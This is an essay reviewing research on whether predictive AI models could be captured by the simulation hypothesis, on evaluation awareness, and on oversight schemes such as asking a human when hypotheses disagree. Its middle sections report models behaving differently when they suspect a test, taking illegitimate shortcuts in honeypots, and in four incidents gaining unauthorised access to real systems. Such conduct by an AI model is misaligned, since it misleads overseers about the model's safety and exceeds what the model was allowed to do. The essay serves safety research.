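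Hubinger and colleagues think the simplest rule is probably to consider every data stream that could be the source of the input and infer which are most likely. A network with this rule is a general inductor, so it is open to anthropic capture. A network with a fixed physical camera needs a built-in distribution over physical cameras that leaves out simulated ones. Specifying that distribution takes extra information, so a bias towards simplicity would disfavor such a network.

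A deceptive agent might not have to store any rule about its data, because it can work out as it goes which predictions would gain it the most power. But it does have to keep track of how well it is achieving its own goal, which also takes information. Hubinger and colleagues think deception is less of a danger for models trained only to predict than for models trained to satisfy human preferences, because "predict the next token" is a very simple goal for a system that already understands the world.

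The claim about the simplest camera is a conjecture. Hubinger and colleagues don't estimate the length of either rule, and they expect that only looking inside real models can settle how those models turn knowledge of the world into predictions. "Consider every possible source" is a short instruction, but a network that carries it out also needs machinery for coming up with sources and testing them against the data. A network could instead learn what web pages are like without representing a choice between sources. It would then behave as if it had a fixed physical camera, even though it had no rule excluding simulations.

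### Does it help a model to know what it is?

Hubinger and colleagues also claim that situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own place in the world, matters very little for predicting text in pretraining. In a comment on the online version, Jacob Pfau objected that this seems to clash with their worry about anthropic reasoning. Pfau expected situational awareness to become more useful as developers clean their data more strictly, for example by removing duplicates. A model that knows duplicates were removed can expect not to see the same document again.

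Hubinger replied that situational awareness does matter in pretraining, though less than when a model acts directly in the world. The paper mentions several ways it could help. A model could predict its data better by understanding how developers select that data. It could use what it knows about its own structure to predict other AIs or papers on machine learning. It might also have to predict its own earlier outputs, if some appear in the training text.

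All these benefits come from ordinary facts about companies, data sets and software. A model can get them by representing the physical camera in more detail, without representing whether the companies are simulated. However, a model that represents itself as a program would also represent that someone could run a million copies of it on invented data. Pfau's point therefore makes it more likely that a model will represent the premises of a simulation argument, but it gives no reason to expect training to favour the conclusion.

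### Do networks prefer short programs?

The argument about cameras assumes that training favours solutions with short descriptions. The best theoretical support for this comes from Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at every training step. Musat considers looped networks, which can apply the same layers as many times as they need and have a growing memory, and whose weights have a fixed precision. If a function has description length K, the smallest total weight with which such a network can compute it grows in proportion to

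K / log2(K)

For a function that takes a million bits to describe, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest permitted size, though it becomes exact only as K goes to infinity. The formula doesn't include running time, so weight decay, unlike a speed prior, doesn't penalize a short program for taking a very long time to run.

If training worked like this, it would favour the general inductor whenever the inductor had the shorter description. But most language models aren't looped. They pass each token through a fixed number of layers and can compute for longer only by writing out intermediate steps as text. Musat's result also concerns the best network that exists, whereas training improves a network through small local changes and may never find the best one.

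Even the best network would be a single program, whereas Solomonoff induction averages the predictions of every program that fits the data. Spreading probability over all possible settings of the weights could give a similar average, and Bushnaq proves error bounds for this kind of learning that hold even on data unlike the training data. But ordinary training keeps only one setting, and Musat's preliminary work suggests that the usual ways of spreading probability over weights don't reproduce the universal prior. So a trained network can consider many explanations only if its single program does so internally.

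### Networks that infer hidden causes

Researchers can test whether a network does this by training it on data from a source they have built. They often use a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. Suppose the source keeps repeating a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. If you see a 1 and don't know where in the pattern you are, you should be two-thirds confident that it is the fixed 1 and one-third confident that it is the random bit. If another 1 follows, the second 1 must be the random bit, because a 0 always follows the random bit. Your probabilities for the hidden states are called your belief state.

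In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict such sources. They looked for belief states in the activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. For one source with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The researchers found the same fractal in the network's 64 activations using only a linear map. It emerged gradually during training and vanished when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

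Another of their sources emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether those two differ. Different belief states often lead to the same prediction for the next bit, so a network could predict that bit without distinguishing between them. But the trained network kept this information, which it would need only for later predictions. The distances between its internal states closely matched the distances between belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with only 0.31 for the distances between next-bit predictions.

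*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, a 2025 follow-up, finds that the match with Bayes' rule is systematically imperfect because attention, the mechanism through which a transformer uses earlier tokens, modifies the ideal updates.

Each of these networks had seen only one source. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six existing language models on 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters from one source, with no explanation. The predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear map recovered the belief state from the activations with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the source.

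The researchers also replaced the belief state inside the models at the last ten positions with another one, and the predictions moved towards what the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. So language models can work out the structure of an unfamiliar source from the prompt alone and keep track of its hidden state. But the researchers had chosen sources that the models predict well, and they accept that the changes may have worked only through the part of the belief that determines the next letter.

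Real text has far more hidden causes than these strings. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added one more to ordinary-looking text written by a language model. As the model wrote, Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions, which changed at random about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a small network on about 100 million tokens of this text, and could identify the current direction from the small network's activations 57.7% of the time. An ideal observer who knew exactly how the nudging worked would be right 76.2% of the time, and guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

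This is quite close to the case of simulators who tamper with a data stream. A network can learn to track interference from outside the text without being told about it, because doing so improves its predictions. Jerpelea estimates that each token carries 0.05 to 0.1 nats (about 0.07 to 0.14 bits) of evidence about the direction. If simulators left regular traces like these in the training data, a network would probably learn to predict more of them, but it couldn't learn this from simulators who left no traces until some important decision.

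A network's success on familiar data also doesn't show what it will do with unfamiliar data. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that knowing the ideal beliefs for the training sequences doesn't let us predict whether or how a network will generalise to states it has never seen.

### The prior that training teaches

Suppose each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random from some collection. If a network reaches the lowest possible loss, it makes exactly the same predictions as a Bayesian whose prior matches the true frequencies of those sources. For a language model, the sources might be authors, websites or kinds of document. If 3% of the documents are recipes, the network should initially assign a 3% probability to a new document being a recipe, then update that probability based on the document's first words.

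This gives a network a well-founded prior over sources like those in its training data, but not one for the simulation hypothesis, which is about all the documents together. Either they all reached the network through a simulation or none of them did, so there is no frequency to learn. An open-ended search would have to get its prior from something else, such as description length.

One could try to teach a network that prior by drawing the sources from a universal machine. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues did this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), using random programs in a language of seven instructions. They ran each program for at most 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and at most 256 symbols of output. In theory, a network with enough capacity that learned perfectly from such data would converge on a version of the universal prior with the same limits. As the limits were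 raised, that version would approach the universal prior.

In practice, larger networks predicted better, and all of them beat a rather loose benchmark based on the lengths of the programs. Transformers trained on this data also did slightly better on other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. On a separate collection of random sources with limited memory, for which the best possible predictor is known, the largest transformer matched it. But the transformers failed when those sequences were four times as long as in training, whereas a predictor that had found the program behind a sequence could have kept running it.

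The researchers don't claim that their networks are universal. Even a perfectly trained network would have learned a prior over programs that stop within 1,000 steps, which is far too few to compute a universe with simulators in it. The experiment does show that networks can learn something like a prior over programs if someone puts one in the training data, which people who train language models on web pages don't do.

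### Are language models already Solomonoff inductors?

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that ordinary training leads to the universal prior anyway. Given a text x, they build a program from the trained model, a compressed version of x, the number of steps the model needs to decompress it, and a random seed from which the model generates a continuation. Each seed gives a different program. Wan and Mei add up 2^(-program length) over all the seeds and compare the total with M(x), the universal prior probability of x.

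The paper proves that this total can't exceed M(x), because it includes only some of the programs that output x. The paper also shows that a lower loss means a shorter compressed text, which brings the total closer to M(x), but it doesn't prove that the total ever gets close. The same proof would work for a Markov chain of order 3, which also compresses text better as its loss falls.

Wan and Mei also treat the model's weights as part of the universal machine, so the weights add nothing to a program's length. For a model with eight billion 16-bit weights, this leaves out 128 billion bits. They conclude that the model's predictions approximate Solomonoff induction by assuming that their total is close to M(x). Since all their programs run the same model and differ only in the seed, the total isn't an average over rival explanations of the data, and none of the programs describes another universe.

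Their experiments don't fill this gap. For classification prompts, they chose examples where the model had given the correct label a low probability. This raised accuracy for every model and data set they tried, compared with choosing examples the model was already confident about, in one case from 76.6% to 90.1%. The method is useful, but many theories of learning imply that hard examples are more informative.

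*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the general objection that a low loss is compatible with a network weighing programs by their length but is not evidence that it does so, because any good predictor exploits the regularities in its data.

### Good predictions without the right law

A network can even predict well without finding a simple law that would explain its data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests this with a model that predicts planetary orbits. The idea is that how a model extrapolates from a small amount of new data reveals its assumptions about the world. If the orbit model assumed Newtonian mechanics, its force predictions should follow Newton's law of gravitation.

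The model predicted the planets' paths very accurately but showed no bias towards Newtonian mechanics. A search for a formula that matched its guesses about forces produced a nonsensical law. Models that did better on tests of this kind also adapted better to new tasks that depend on the same underlying world, so finding the right law has benefits, but predicting the training data accurately didn't require it.

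Newton's law describes a great deal of data very briefly, so a search that strongly favoured short programs should have found it. If training missed a law that explains the data directly, it seems less likely to find a program that explains them by way of another universe. But this is only one specialised model, and a larger one trained on more varied data might do better.

### An idea in the training text

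A language model can learn Newton's law of gravity from textbooks, without having to discover it in the movements of the planets. It can learn the simulation hypothesis in the same way, from novels, philosophy papers and forum posts about simulated worlds. A model needs the concept to predict these texts. This weakens the objection that a network wouldn't use capacity to represent the hypothesis, since it already uses most of the capacity required.

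A model must have the concept of the simulation hypothesis to predict a philosophy seminar about it, but it can have the concept without applying it to its own data. If it did apply the hypothesis, it would give some weight to what simulators might want the text to contain, even when predicting a weather report. Training on stories about simulations gives it no direct reason to do this, because the weather reports in the training data continue as weather reports normally do.

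Some of the text does make the connection. Hubinger and colleagues published their argument online, and a model trained on it can learn to continue an essay in which a language model concludes that its data are simulated. That would still be a prediction about an essay, and the conclusion would affect the weather report only if the network also used it when predicting text unrelated to simulations.

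In principle, researchers could look for this with the methods that revealed belief states. They could find the activations that distinguish texts about simulated worlds from other texts, strengthen them, and see how the weather report changes. If the model merely starts to write about simulations, they have found the concept of a simulation. The hypothesis that the training data are simulated is harder to find. Balcells and colleagues could calculate the correct belief at every position and check whether the activations matched it, but nobody can calculate the correct belief about this hypothesis. Researchers also can't train a detector on examples of both simulated and real data, because the available data are either all simulated or all real.

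## Do current AI models suspect that their situation is artificial?

Researchers have no direct way to check whether a language model gives any weight to the hypothesis that all its data are simulated, but they can measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. Developers care about this because they judge a model's safety largely by its behaviour in tests, and a model that behaves differently in tests would mislead them.

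Nearly all the models in these studies were trained to do more than predict text. After prediction training, developers usually train a model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well on some task. Much of this further training happens in artificial environments that the developers have built, so the model can learn how common such environments are and what they look like. A pure predictor has no comparable way to learn how often training data are simulated, so these models' suspicions are weak evidence about pure predictors.

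### Telling tests from real use

In 2025 Needham and colleagues studied whether the most capable models of the time could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) recounts that the models did better than chance, but even the best did worse than a simple human baseline. The study measured how well models classify transcripts, which a model can do without considering whether it is being tested itself.

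Some models do suspect that their situation is artificial. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. It told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the technical report released with the model, Anthropic called the rates of evaluation awareness significant and noted that the model doesn't always put this awareness into words. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

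Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, as well as its words. An investigator with tools for reading those states reviewed each transcript from a set of automated audits, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

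The 43% excludes transcripts in which the model seemed to suspect a test but didn't act on the suspicion, since those score between 2 and 5. It also doesn't show how the model's choices changed. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much better or worse awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports a much higher figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, so the figure doesn't conflict with Anthropic's 43%.

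The institute was testing the model, so the model's suspicion was correct. How well it can tell tests from real use depends on how often it also suspects a test when nobody is testing it. Suppose that 1 conversation in 100 is a test, and that the model suspects a test in 96% of tests and 48% of real conversations. Then only about 2% of its suspicions are correct. If it suspects a test in just under 1% of real conversations, about half of its suspicions are correct.

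In either case, the suspicion is about who wrote the prompt and why, so even a predictor that assumes its data comes from a fixed physical camera could share it. The prompt often contains evidence of a test, such as an oddly convenient opportunity to misbehave.

### Does the suspicion change what a model does?

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a quick experiment with Claude Fable 5.2. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. The experiment used a honeypot, a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same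 line made hardly any difference, with 57% before and 53% after.

Fable 5.2 also took almost no shortcuts in most of the other honeypots that peralice tried, but it did take shortcuts on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. So the model may have been reacting to how much the honeypots looked like traps, even without the extra line. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

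OpenAI researchers got a different result with a similar intervention. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. It compared the models' success rate in tests with their rate for comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only when someone is watching.

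Hsu and Arnesen then told the models that they were being evaluated, and performance didn't change significantly. When they told the models what the evaluation was for, performance moved substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

Differences in setup could explain the apparent conflict between the two experiments. peralice told Fable 5.2 in one line that the benchmark measured agents' behaviour, which comes close to revealing the purpose of a task with an obvious shortcut. The experiments also used different models and tasks.

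Similarly, suspecting that simulators exist hardly changes a predictor's output unless the predictor also has a theory of what they want. Hsu and Arnesen's models could often form a theory about their testers, right or wrong, because people write a great deal about how they test AI. There is no comparable evidence about the aims of beings outside the universe.

A model can also wrongly think that its situation is artificial. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems.

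### An internal signal for "this is a test"

A model may represent more than its writing reveals, so researchers have also looked for evaluation awareness in its activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, began with 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt to get a direction, and could then measure how far the activations for any new prompt lay along it.

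They tested this on six models with freely available weights, using real users' messages to chatbots and questions from an honesty benchmark. In every model, the best layer separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7. This means that the direction correctly ranks a random pair, one prompt of each kind, more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models rarely mentioned a test. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 responses from each model to the honesty questions, and another model found no signs of evaluation awareness in between 93.9% and 99.8% of them. The internal signal didn't predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. For four of the six models, a random direction predicted this at least as well by one of the two measures.

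Yet pushing the activations towards the "evaluator" side made the models write about tests more. The average score for this rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale, depending on the model.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) looked for such a signal in 35 models. It usually found the clearest one around the middle of the network, and the highest AUROC was 0.86. But adding the direction at a single layer barely changed behaviour in the three models tested. One of those was a version of Qwen3-8B, a model that wrote more about tests when Heidari and colleagues added their direction. One explanation is that the direction mostly represents the topic of testing, so strengthening it could make the model write about tests without acting as if it were in one. The two studies also added their directions in different ways, which might explain the different results instead.

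The model with the AUROC of 0.86 was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has only about a billion weights. Such a small model had the clearest signal, so much of that signal probably reflects the style of the prompts. Benchmark questions are tidier than messages from chatbot users, and many are also about different subjects. *Xeno-Interpretability* suggests treating evaluation awareness as several loosely related phenomena, because we can't yet reliably connect what a model represents about its situation with what it writes or does.

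Heidari and colleagues also have some evidence about models trained mainly to predict. The developers of Olmo 3 publish versions of the model from different stages of training, including a base model, which has not yet been trained to be an assistant. The base models already distinguished tests from real use, though less well than the later versions, but they rarely wrote about the difference. Only 0.5% of responses from the smaller base model and 0.9% from the larger one showed any sign of evaluation awareness. These figures rose to 3.7% and 3.4% after the next stage, in which the models learned from examples of good responses.

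So a network can learn this distinction without reinforcement learning. We would expect this of a good predictor, because benchmark questions and chat messages are different kinds of document with different continuations. The result is evidence that prediction training leads a network to represent the source of a document, but not that the network represents a single source for all documents together.

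### Dates that look like fiction

When Google's Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, it sometimes rejected the correct date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes a test of an early version by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The model's training data ended in 2024, and when Karpathy told it that the year was 2025, it accused him of trickery. He then discovered that he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it on, the model checked the headlines he had shown it and accepted the date. It wrote, "My internal clock was wrong," according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

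*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a case in which a user asked Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter and the model treated the contents as fiction. One reason was that its instructions gave the date as November 18, 2025, which it took to be in the future. Another was that the newsletter mentioned GPT-5, a real OpenAI model that it believed didn't exist. It decided to work "within this imagined future".

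This mistake comes from a sensible inference. In a collection of text that ends in 2024, nearly every document dated November 2025 is a forecast, a story or a typing error, so a predictor trained on that text should expect the next document with that date to be one too. But people always use a model after its training data ends, when dates past the cutoff are normal.

OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an older model, showed a rougher version of the same effect when Hubinger and colleagues asked it to judge whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. However, it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also missed implausible dates, accepting an article about snow in New York dated July and one about midterm elections dated to years that had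 none. Hubinger and colleagues only weakly believe that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

A predictor can make these errors by considering too few explanations, without a general search over possible sources. For example, a predictor with a fixed physical camera would make them if it was too sure of when data collection stopped. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it needn't be sure, because developers may well train a model on newer data later.

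Karpathy's conversation also suggests how limited the model's doubt was. If Gemini 3 had suspected that someone was simulating everything it saw, the search results should have looked as doubtful as Karpathy's word, since simulators could produce both. But it accepted them and changed its mind about the date. That is how a system behaves when it distrusts one speaker and has found an independent source. (One could reply that the reinforcement learning Gemini 3 had received taught it to defer to search results, whatever it suspected.)

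### Recognising machine-written text

A model might also infer that a machine wrote the text in front of it. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, text-davinci-002 wrote a short, bland article about jobs and the misuse of technology, called "The future of AI". When the text continued with "This article was written by", the model completed the sentence with "an AI writer". The model was set to always choose the most probable next token, so this was its best guess about the author.

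With the same words straight after the title, before there was any article to judge, its guess was "Sophia". Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised its own output as the kind of text an AI produces. They also offer a duller explanation, which is that a late sentence about who wrote an article may be common only when the author is an AI. (Sophia is also the name of a well-known robot, so the first guess may not have been a human author either.)

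The example is old and weak. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, so it wasn't a pure predictor, and the fine-tuning may have made it more likely to mention AI. When Hubinger and colleagues repeated the test, they got different outputs, apparently because OpenAI had changed the model.

The inference doesn't require fine-tuning, though, and it will become more reasonable as machines improve. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to chess. An exceptionally strong game was most likely played by two people in 1990, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly played by a computer. Excellent writing on a hard problem will likewise become increasingly strong evidence of an AI author, and a predictor will continue it as an AI would. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a serious danger in its own right, because the AI being predicted might be malign.

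A stranger problem arises if a model concludes that it produced the input itself. Any prediction it makes is then correct, because the next words are whatever it outputs. Log loss no longer favours one continuation over another, so it is hard to say anything about what the model will do. A language model is in this position whenever it continues its own earlier output, but a model with a fixed physical camera could also conclude that it produced its input.

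### A stronger experiment

A better test would measure the probabilities that a base model gives to the next words. Asking the model whether it was in a simulation would be of little use, because it would only predict how a document containing that question continues.

Researchers could show the model the same weather report after each of two passages. In the first passage, a random number generator produces a one-in-a-million result that saves someone's research project. In the second, an equally unlikely result makes no difference to anyone. If the model takes convenient luck as evidence of simulators, and expects them to interfere again, the first passage should change its predictions for the weather report more than the second. Convenient luck is also common in stories, so the researchers would need a third passage from an obvious work of fiction for comparison. They could then repeat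 the test on a copy of the model trained without text about simulated worlds. If the effect remained, the model couldn't simply be imitating essays about the simulation hypothesis.

This test would detect only a strong effect. In the earlier example, giving the simulation hypothesis a weight of 1% changed the network's probabilities for ordinary words by one part in ten thousand. Two copies of a network trained from different random initializations would probably differ by more than that.

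Researchers could get a clearer answer by interfering with the training data themselves, as Jerpelea did by nudging the model that wrote the text. Jerpelea's nudges had no purpose that a network could discover, but researchers could alter reports of elections and court cases, always in favour of the same invented company, and leave everything else alone. They could then give a report of a medical trial in which that company has a stake to both the trained model and an otherwise identical model trained on unaltered text. If the first model gives a higher probability to a result that favours the company, it may have inferred something about the aims of whoever altered the data, or it might have learned only that this company tends to do well. To separate the two, the researchers could leave a visible trace in each altered report, such as an unusual spelling, and check whether the model expects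 that trace in the medical report too.

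## Can a predictor be kept from acting on the simulation hypothesis?

Developers could try to build a predictor that never considers the simulation hypothesis. They could also accept that it will, and try to stop the hypothesis from affecting its outputs or the decisions people base on them.

### Training for a fixed physical camera

Hubinger and colleagues want a predictor with a fixed physical camera. If the predictor correctly understands how its developers collect data, it has no reason to predict what simulated cameras would show, because those are different cameras. It could believe that a trillion simulated copies of its camera exist without changing its predictions.

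Ensuring that training produces this kind of predictor is difficult, because a general inductor can fit the training data equally well and may be simpler. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that basic training techniques or careful prompting will solve the problem. They think developers will need interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to be confident that they have the right kind of predictor.

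The developers would have to find where the network represents the source of its data, then check that physical cameras are the only possible sources that affect its predictions. Checking this on ordinary text wouldn't be enough, because other sources might start to affect its predictions only after a very strange input.

A physical camera may not be enough either. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor imagines aliens who build real planets resembling Earth, which Taylor calls zoos, and use tiny robots to influence what people there write. The cameras in these zoos are also physical, so the predictor's camera model would have to specify our Earth in particular. A malign AI on our own Earth could also manipulate people into writing what it wants, and its influence would then reach the data through a real camera.

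### Asking only for plausible things

Developers could also avoid inputs that make a simulation seem more likely. Which inputs they need to avoid depends on the predictor's prior for the simulation hypothesis. Suppose the prior is one in a million, and simulators would produce the event described in the input with a probability of 1%. To keep the hypothesis's probability below about 1% after the predictor sees the input, developers can describe only events that have at least a one-in-a-million chance in the ordinary world. If the prior is one in a thousand, the event needs at least a one-in-a-thousand chance. Developers don't know the prior, so they don't know which events are too unlikely to describe.

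This precaution can conflict with others. Predictions can be self-fulfilling. If a trusted model predicts that a share price will fall, people may sell and make it fall. To avoid this, Hubinger and colleagues consider having people commit to ignoring the prediction if a random number generator produces a certain number. The developers then tell the predictor that this number came up, so it predicts a world that its answer can't affect. But if the number rarely comes up, this input might suggest a simulation, or a deceptive AI that has tampered with the generator. A number that comes up half the time would be less suspicious, but people would have to ignore half of their predictions.

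Hubinger and colleagues suggest trying less and less likely prompts and stopping when the answers no longer improve, as a precaution against predicting malign AIs. This would also avoid needlessly raising the probability the predictor assigns to being in a simulation, though it wouldn't help with a task that needs an implausible prompt.

### Refusing to give in to simulators

If simulators want to influence real predictors, they have no reason to simulate one that they know will ignore them, just as blackmailers have little reason to target someone who never pays. Hubinger and colleagues mention the possibility of a predictor that ignores simulators, but think it would be very hard to make a pure predictor do this. It would probably require training something more like an agent, which they are trying to avoid.

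Under log loss, ignoring the simulation hypothesis can greatly increase a predictor's expected loss. Suppose a predictor assigns 90% probability to the next word being "surrender", mostly because of the hypothesis that simulators will put it there. If it reports 90%, its expected loss is about 0.47 bits. If it ignores the simulators and reports 0.1%, its expected loss is about 9 bits. It would report 0.1% only if its objective included something besides the accuracy of this prediction, such as whether its policy discourages people from running simulations.

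Even then, the policy would deter only simulators who could work out how the predictor would respond and who cared about that. Hubinger and colleagues also doubt that developers can control which decision theory a predictor learns, if it makes sense to say that a predictor has one.

### Weighing decisions by their stakes

Matolcsi recommends another approach in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*. People leave the predictor's probabilities alone but act as if they were in an unsimulated world, because their choices usually matter far more there. If there is only a 1% chance that the world is unsimulated, but the stakes there are a million times as high, the unsimulated case outweighs the simulated one by about 10,000 to 1 (0.01 × 1,000,000 against 0.99 × 1). The two would carry equal weight if the stakes were only 99 times as high.

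Matolcsi gives a decent chance to seeing "Thanks for your work" in the sky after finishing the post, just before the simulation ends, because simulators might be especially interested in people who write about simulations. But Matolcsi wouldn't bet $100 on it, because the winnings would be worthless to someone about to disappear, while losing $100 in the real world would matter.

The million-to-one ratio is an assumption, and it may not hold, because some simulations might be enormous or simulators might reward simulated people with resources in the outer world. Matolcsi thinks unsimulated worlds still matter more because they are much bigger in total. But if the stakes were only ten times as high in the unsimulated case, the simulated case would outweigh it by about ten to one.

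People also have to get the right number from the predictor. Suppose that in Matolcsi's story about the oracle, war has a 95% chance of satisfying the President in the real world and no chance in a simulation. An oracle that assigns a 1% probability to being in the real world will report 0.95%, which is the answer log loss rewards. If it weighted the two cases by their stakes, it would report about 95%. People could ask what would happen if the world were unsimulated, but they couldn't check whether the oracle was answering that question.

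Taylor considers designing the predictor to give more weight to being somewhere its predictions affect a large part of the universe. Someone would then have to define importance before the predictor had learned which parts of the universe matter. If the definition overrated some region of space, aliens could give their zoo planets access to that region to raise the planets' weight. Taylor is pessimistic about getting the definition right, and reports that Christiano was too.

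In a comment on Taylor's post, Vanessa Kosoy points out that an agent with the right goals wouldn't need a separate definition of importance, because it could work out the stakes from its goals. But a system that is still learning its goals can't do this. For example, if a system learns by watching a human teacher and inferring what the teacher values, simulators could show it a teacher who appears to value whatever the simulators want. The system can't use the stakes to dismiss this evidence, because it doesn't yet know what is at stake.

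### Asking a person when the hypotheses disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a system that imitates a person and asks for help when it is unsure. Each of its hypotheses is a model of what the person would do. The system updates the hypotheses' probabilities by Bayes' rule and keeps a set of leading ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to that action, and with the remaining probability it asks the person to choose.

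Suppose one hypothesis gives a person a 70% chance of approving a request and a 30% chance of rejecting it, and another gives 60% and 40%. The lowest probabilities are 60% for approving and 30% for rejecting. These add up to 90%, so the system asks the person the remaining 10% of the time. Now add a malign hypothesis that gives a 100% chance of rejection. The lowest probabilities become 0% and 30%, so the system asks 70% of the time. If the person approves the request, the system can rule out the malign hypothesis.

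As long as the true hypothesis is in the leading set, the system is never more likely to take an action on its own than the person would be to take it. Rejections still become more common overall in this example, because the person rejects some of the requests the system passes on. The system therefore imitates the person well only if it asks less often over time.

Cohen and colleagues prove that it does. Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and let α be the threshold for the leading set. A hypothesis is in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the heavier hypotheses. They prove three main results:

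- The true hypothesis stays in the leading set forever with a probability of at least 1 - α/w.
- If you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results, the expected total is at most (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³. Since this is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero.
- While the true hypothesis stays in the set, any event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge is also unlikely with the system in charge. This assumes that the world reacts to an action in the same way whoever takes it.

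The second limit can be very loose. If w is one in a thousand, α is one in a million and there are two possible actions, the true hypothesis has at most a 0.1% chance of ever dropping out of the set, but the limit on the total is about 5 × 10^22. The system could ask at every step for longer than anyone could wait and still be within that limit.

It did much better in a small simulated test. The system learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with roughly half a million hypotheses about how the human agent chooses. In 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a request, it asked the agent an average of about 487 times. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

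All these guarantees require the true hypothesis to be among those the system considers, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many realistic settings. The developers also have to set α well below w without knowing w. Imitating one person makes it easier to include the true hypothesis, because the system can be larger than the person it models. The person can also always answer the system's queries, whereas nobody can supply the answer when a predictor is asked about the world in ten years' time.

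### How many questions would it take?

Christiano raised doubts in the discussion of Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Suppose there are a million equally likely hypotheses, only one of them true, and each of the others gives a false warning at a different decision. The system may then need to ask about a million questions, because each answer rules out only one hypothesis. So the number of questions can grow in proportion to 1/w. By contrast, an ordinary Bayesian predictor's total loss grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, which here is about 20 bits.

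Cohen replied that ordinary data would quickly rule out most false hypotheses, since few would predict, for example, the exact wording of a paragraph. After that, the number of questions would depend on how much weight the malign hypotheses have compared with the true one.

Kosoy sketched a simpler rule for yes-or-no predictions in which the ratio is explicit. Suppose the malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε, and the true one has at least δ. The system answers on its own if the hypotheses on one side outweigh those on the other by more than ε, or if they all agree. Otherwise, it asks. Malign hypotheses can't change an answer that has such a large lead. If every hypothesis makes definite predictions, the number of questions is roughly

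log2(1/ε) + ε/δ

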